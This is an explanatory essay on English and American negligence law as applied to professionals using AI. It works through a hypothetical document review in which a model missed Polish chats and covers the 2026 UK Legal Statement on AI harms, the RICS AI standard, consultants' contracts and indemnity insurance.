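The usual English test for professional negligence comes from a medical case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient was badly hurt during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and nobody restrained him. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the jury found for the hospital. According to isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a case summary for surveyors, lawyers widely accept that the same test applies to every profession.

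A professional passes the *Bolam* test by following a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper, even if other competent people would have acted differently. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that a later case, *Bolitho*, added the requirement that the opinion withstand logical analysis. According to isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords held that a judge can find a professional negligent despite expert evidence in their favour if the experts' view is not reasonable or responsible.

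American judges had gone further in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), whose text appears in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather. Each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. A weather station broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the tugs' radios, which belonged to the captains, didn't work. Four other tows had taken shelter, and one of the two captains said he would have done the same if he had received a forecast like that evening's.

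The tugs' owner argued that most companies didn't supply radios, and in fact only one line did. Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts decide how much care is required. He also gave a narrower reason, which was that the owner couldn't rely on custom because there was no settled custom against radios.

*Bolam* and *The T.J. Hooper* differ less than they seem to. An English judge can use *Bolitho* to reject a common practice that makes no sense, and Hand accepted that reasonable care usually matches common practice. But *Bolam* still starts from what competent professionals do, so a law firm that skips a precaution has a good defence if many careful firms skip it too and can explain why.

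### The UK Legal Statement

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which covers harm that nobody intended. Six lawyers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted the statement. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce as a government-supported initiative that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce.

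The statement does not bind any court, but Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) says it is likely to influence judges. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* says English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

Its main conclusion is that existing law is enough. Professionals have to use AI with the same reasonable skill and care as any other tool. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) lists ways to fall short of this standard, including choosing an unsuitable model, failing to investigate it properly before use, and failing to test or validate its output effectively. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters.

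Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes two passages that bear directly on unfamiliar documents. The first calls for enough testing to check that a system is "suitable and appropriate for the task envisaged", and the second warns that a professional who does not oversee a system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent". Neither specifies how closely the test must match the documents. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the statement's view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", which leaves much to expert witnesses.

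The statement also warns against avoiding AI altogether. Its examples include an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud in a very large set of transactions, and a solicitor in the business courts who doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. A client who gets that advice and chooses human reviewers would have no complaint on that ground. If a firm has tested a model on emails but not on chats, it can also use the model for the emails and have people read the chats.

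Vos (2024) had made the same argument two years earlier in *Damned if you do and damned if you don’t*, asking why relying on a 99% accurate tool might count as careful when relying on a 95% accurate one might not, and adding that accuracy doesn't fall on a linear scale. In the Polish example, if relevant documents are as common among the chats as among the emails and the model finds only 20% of the relevant chats, its overall recall is still 83%. A court told only that figure might think the tool adequate.

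### Was it careless not to test the chats?

The manufacturer's lawyers would start with what the firm knew. Any list of the files would have shown 20,000 chats in Polish, but the test contained no chats and nothing in Polish. The "task envisaged" included reading those chats, so the lawyers would argue that nobody had tested the tool for it.

They would add that a test would have been cheap. A Polish-speaking lawyer could have labelled 400 chats in about eight hours, at a cost of £1,200 at £150 an hour. The labels would almost certainly have shown that the model was missing most of the relevant chats.

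In a later case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. With B at £1,200 and L at £2 million, the test was worth doing if it reduced the chance of the loss by more than about 1 in 1,700. English judges don't apply the formula mechanically, but they do weigh cost against risk.

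The £2 million figure relies on hindsight, since most folders of chats contain no decisive message. But the customer had claimed £3 million from the start, so the law firm knew roughly what such a message could be worth.

The firm has better arguments. A competent lawyer might have seen no reason to expect a failure, because current models read Polish well and studies of multilingual legal reasoning have found no simple ranking of languages by accuracy. The firm tested the tool on a proper sample, and it might call experts who also test once per matter. It could also argue that the manufacturer knew about the AI and wanted a quick, cheap review.

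The last point is weak. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* explains that telling a client about AI doesn't excuse a failure to take reasonable care in choosing or supervising it. A client can agree to a narrower job, but the firm would have had to tell the client that nobody had checked the model on the Polish chats.

The model's good general performance in Polish is only partly reassuring. It may have failed on the factory's chats because of nicknames, or because the software split each conversation into single messages, so that "May is fine" reached the model without the question before it. The manufacturer probably has the stronger case on breach, because the firm could see both differences before it ran the prompt and could have checked their effect in a day.

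The answer changes if the unfamiliar material was hard to see. If the key message was one of 40 Polish chats pasted into English email threads, the file list would not show the chats, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The firm would then have taken the ordinary precautions and missed something they seldom catch.

### Would a competent firm have run a detector?

The manufacturer might argue that the law firm was negligent not to use an OOD detector, just as the tug owners were negligent not to carry radios. Firms can run a detector on their own computers at little cost, and a lawyer who read 50 of the flagged documents would probably have noticed the Polish chats within an hour.

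The comparison fails in two ways. Hand stressed that the radio warned tugs of "dangers of which they can learn in no other way", but the law firm could have learned about the chats by sorting the files by language. Any captain would also understand the radio's forecast, whereas a detector's score doesn't show whether the model's label is wrong. Detectors are also much less reliable on inputs that differ only slightly from familiar ones.

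A detector also adds little in the example with 40 pasted chats, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary emails would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them alongside the chats. Reading every flagged message would take 200 hours and cost £30,000. A competent firm could spend that on a £3 million claim, but it could also reasonably spend the money on something else, such as interviewing the factory's staff.

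The argument for a detector is strongest between these extremes. Suppose 5,000 of the emails are forwarded chats that neither a file list nor a language filter would pick out, because they have the same file type as ordinary emails and are partly in English. A detector could reveal the pattern with little effort, while a random sample of the whole collection might contain too few relevant chats to show that recall was low.

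A court's decision would depend on evidence of what firms do in practice. Under *Bolam*, the firm would need experts to testify that responsible firms rely on file lists and random samples without a detector. That approach would probably satisfy *Bolitho*, because sampling measures errors directly and researchers have seldom tested detectors on legal document review. If detectors become routine in review software, working without one will be harder to defend.

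A firm that runs a detector has to deal with the results, because the log would be a dated record of any warning the firm ignored.

### Would a careful review have found the message?

Even if the law firm was careless, the manufacturer has to show that care would have made a difference. Usually it must prove that the loss would not have happened "but for" the breach. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not.

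Testing 400 chats would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but there was only a 2% chance that the sample would contain the decisive message. The manufacturer's case therefore depends on what would have happened after the test. The firm might have recommended reading all 20,000 chats, which would have taken 400 hours and cost £60,000. The manufacturer would have had to agree, and a reviewer would have had to recognise the message.

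Suppose there was an 80% chance that the manufacturer would have paid and a 64% chance that a reviewer would have marked the message relevant. The 64% is the contract reviewers' recall in the opioid study. The chance of both is 51%, barely enough. If the first figure were 75%, the chance of both would be 48%, which is not enough. A judge is unlikely to multiply percentages like this, but the law firm's lawyers would have reason to contest every step. The manufacturer could answer that 64% is far too low here, because any reviewer who knew the dispute was about a delivery date would notice a message changing it.

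It can also be hard to prove what the software would have done. Clyde & Co, writing about medical claims, warn that a claimant may struggle if nobody can reproduce what appropriate use of the AI would have generated. Mills & Reeve report that, according to the Legal Statement, experts are expected to help by experimenting with prompts and scenarios. In a document review, an expert could rerun a corrected prompt on the same chats if the supplier still offers the same model version. If the label changes between runs, the expert could repeat the prompt 100 times and report how often the model labelled the message relevant.

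An expert could also run a detector on the old files to see whether it would have flagged the message. The law firm should object if the expert chose the detector and threshold after seeing which message mattered. A fairer test would use settings a firm could have chosen at the time, based only on the English emails.

The Legal Statement allows for exceptions to the "but for" test. In *Fairchild*, the House of Lords let asbestos victims recover from employers who had materially increased the risk of disease, because science could not identify which exposure had caused it. The Legal Statement says courts could, in principle, extend this approach to AI. Such an extension seems unlikely to help the manufacturer, because the main uncertainty is about what people would have done, and courts routinely decide such questions.

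The size of the loss also depends on what the customer would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that when a loss depends on how a third party would have acted, the claimant need only prove a real or substantial chance that the third party would have acted in the claimant's favour, and the damages reflect that chance. If the message would have given the manufacturer a 60% chance of avoiding the whole £2 million payment, and otherwise would have changed nothing, the damages would be £1.2 million.

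The law firm would also blame the manufacturer, whose employee took part in the chat and told nobody. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the lost barges were also unfit for the voyage, so the tugs' owner paid only half of the barge owner's loss. English courts can likewise reduce damages for contributory negligence, and Mills & Reeve confirm that the Legal Statement expects this defence to remain available for AI harms. The manufacturer would reply that the law firm was responsible for asking employees what they remembered.

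A firm would find it difficult to recover its losses from the model's developer. Whittaker reports that developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, while suppliers of narrowly targeted applications are more exposed to liability. If a firm bought a review tool under a contract promising that it worked on Polish chats, the firm could have a claim against the supplier under that contract.

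### Cases so far

Few AI liability cases have reached the English courts, and the better-known decisions on lawyers' use of AI concern invented text. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), a judge asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what gave the court the power to make part of an order. The firm replied with a letter quoting a paragraph of the insolvency rules that does not exist, and in a second letter it described the quotation as a summary. The judge called a hearing on the solicitors' conduct. Gatehouse Law's *The Ghost in the Machine* quotes the court's warning that lawyers "cannot outsource the process of legal research or of legal reasoning to an AI".

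Neither *Cork* nor *Ayinde*, the 2025 decision on false citations, was a negligence claim by a client, and neither was decided on the use of a tool outside its tested range. Clients may never learn that a model missed a document, so they may rarely sue for negligence even when the review was careless.

The Law Gazette suggests that future claims are more likely to come from a persuasive analysis that nobody examined closely than from an invented case. Hogan Lovells say that claimants in the United States may assert duties that include choosing an appropriate tool and testing it for the specific use, but that courts still have to decide whether those duties exist.

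### Consultants and their contracts

Anyone can call themselves a management consultant, and most consulting work has no licensing body to write detailed rules or remove people who break them. A court therefore has less guidance on what a competent consultant would have done. English law still implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into most contracts for business services, and experts from other consultancies can give evidence on what that standard requires.

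The contract can set a stricter standard. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026) note in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* that a contract may name the AI system or require a result, such as an accuracy threshold. A consultant who promises a threshold and misses it has broken the contract, even if the work was careful.

A single accuracy threshold can hide a failure on unfamiliar documents. Suppose a consultant promises to sort 50,000 complaints for a bank with 95% accuracy. The model is right on 97.5% of the 48,000 emails but only 40% of the 2,000 transcribed phone calls. Overall accuracy is 95.2%, so the consultant has kept the promise even though the model got most of the calls wrong. If the bank then closes its telephone helpline because the report found few serious complaints there, the error could be expensive. As in a discovery order, the bank and the consultant could agree on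 separate thresholds for large sources and a new test after any change.

Contracts also determine who may rely on a report. A consultant may limit reliance to the client and cap the damages, for example at the fee. A lender who reads the bank's copy would then struggle to recover anything, unless the consultant had also taken on responsibility to the lender. If the report describes its figures as a rough first sort of the complaints, a client who closes a helpline because of them will find it harder to show that its reliance was reasonable.

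The best-known AI dispute in consulting ended without a court ruling. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a system that penalises jobseekers. The report cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. The refund was for fabricated references, not for failing to detect a shift in the documents a model was reading.

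In the Deloitte case, a university researcher noticed the false references because they were in a published report. If a model had instead misread 2,000 case files and produced a wrong percentage, no reader could have found the mistake without access to the files. Deloitte's agreement to repay sets no legal standard for other consultants.

### What surveyors now have to write down

Surveyors, who value and inspect property, have more specific rules. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has applied a mandatory AI standard to its members worldwide since 9 March 2026. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) limits the standard to outputs with a material impact on the service. Its examples include document summaries that a surveyor relies on when writing a report. Many consultants use summaries in a similar way.

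| Stage | What a surveying firm has to do |
|---|---|
| Before buying | Ask the supplier in writing about matters including the training data and its known gaps; record how far anyone has tested the system in practice |
| Before using | Record why AI is the most appropriate tool; enter the system in a register with a date for the next review |
| For an individual output | Write down assumptions, concerns about reliability, and whether the output is fit for its purpose; a named surveyor takes responsibility |
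| For high volumes of output | Check random samples at regular intervals |
| With clients | State in writing, in advance, when and why the firm will use AI |

A written decision would have helped in the Polish example. A lawyer who had to list the assumptions behind the model's labels might have written "the model performs as well on Polish chats as on English emails", and then noticed that nobody had checked it.

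The sampling rule is less demanding than it looks, because Pullinger and Rowlands set no sample size and don't require separate samples for different kinds of document. Suppose a firm extracts rent terms from 3,000 leases, 60 of them Scottish. A random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of including no Scottish leases. The testing rule has a similar gap, since it requires a record of how much testing took place but sets no minimum. A firm that did no testing could comply by recording that fact, although a client suing the firm could use the record as evidence.

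Surveying clients can ask for written information about a system's limitations, the firm's checks on the supplier and the firm's decisions about reliability. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* could obtain less than this about LinkedIn's review, though they were opponents rather than clients. RICS will consider the standard in disciplinary cases and expects judges to consider it too, so the standard will probably shape what counts as competent surveying under *Bolam*.

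The standard does not apply to lawyers or management consultants, but a client could copy its requirements into contracts with them. Its support for the Legal Statement's emphasis on testing is not wholly independent, because Matthew Lavy, who chaired the statement's drafting committee, was also in the RICS working group.

### Will the insurer pay?

Professionals usually carry indemnity insurance against negligence claims, and a client's chance of being compensated can depend on it. Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* warns that policies may exclude unsupervised use of AI. Insurers may also question whether work still counts as a professional service when AI has replaced too much of the human analysis.

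It would be hard to say whether such an exclusion applied to the Polish chats. Lawyers wrote the prompt and checked its results on English emails, which looks like supervision. But nobody read any of the chats or checked their labels, so an insurer could argue that the AI handled that folder unsupervised. The outcome would depend on the policy's wording and on whether the firm had kept records of what it checked.

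Many insurance policies may not mention AI. Clyde & Co call this "silent AI", where a policy neither clearly covers nor excludes losses from AI-assisted decisions, and advise insurers to review their wording. Hughes-Williams and Brain expect underwriters to ask firms how they govern and audit their use of AI. Before a large review, a firm could usefully ask its insurer whether the policy covers documents that the model labelled and no person read. Surveyors have a further reason to ask, because the RICS standard requires their client terms to state the extent of indemnity cover for AI where that information is available.
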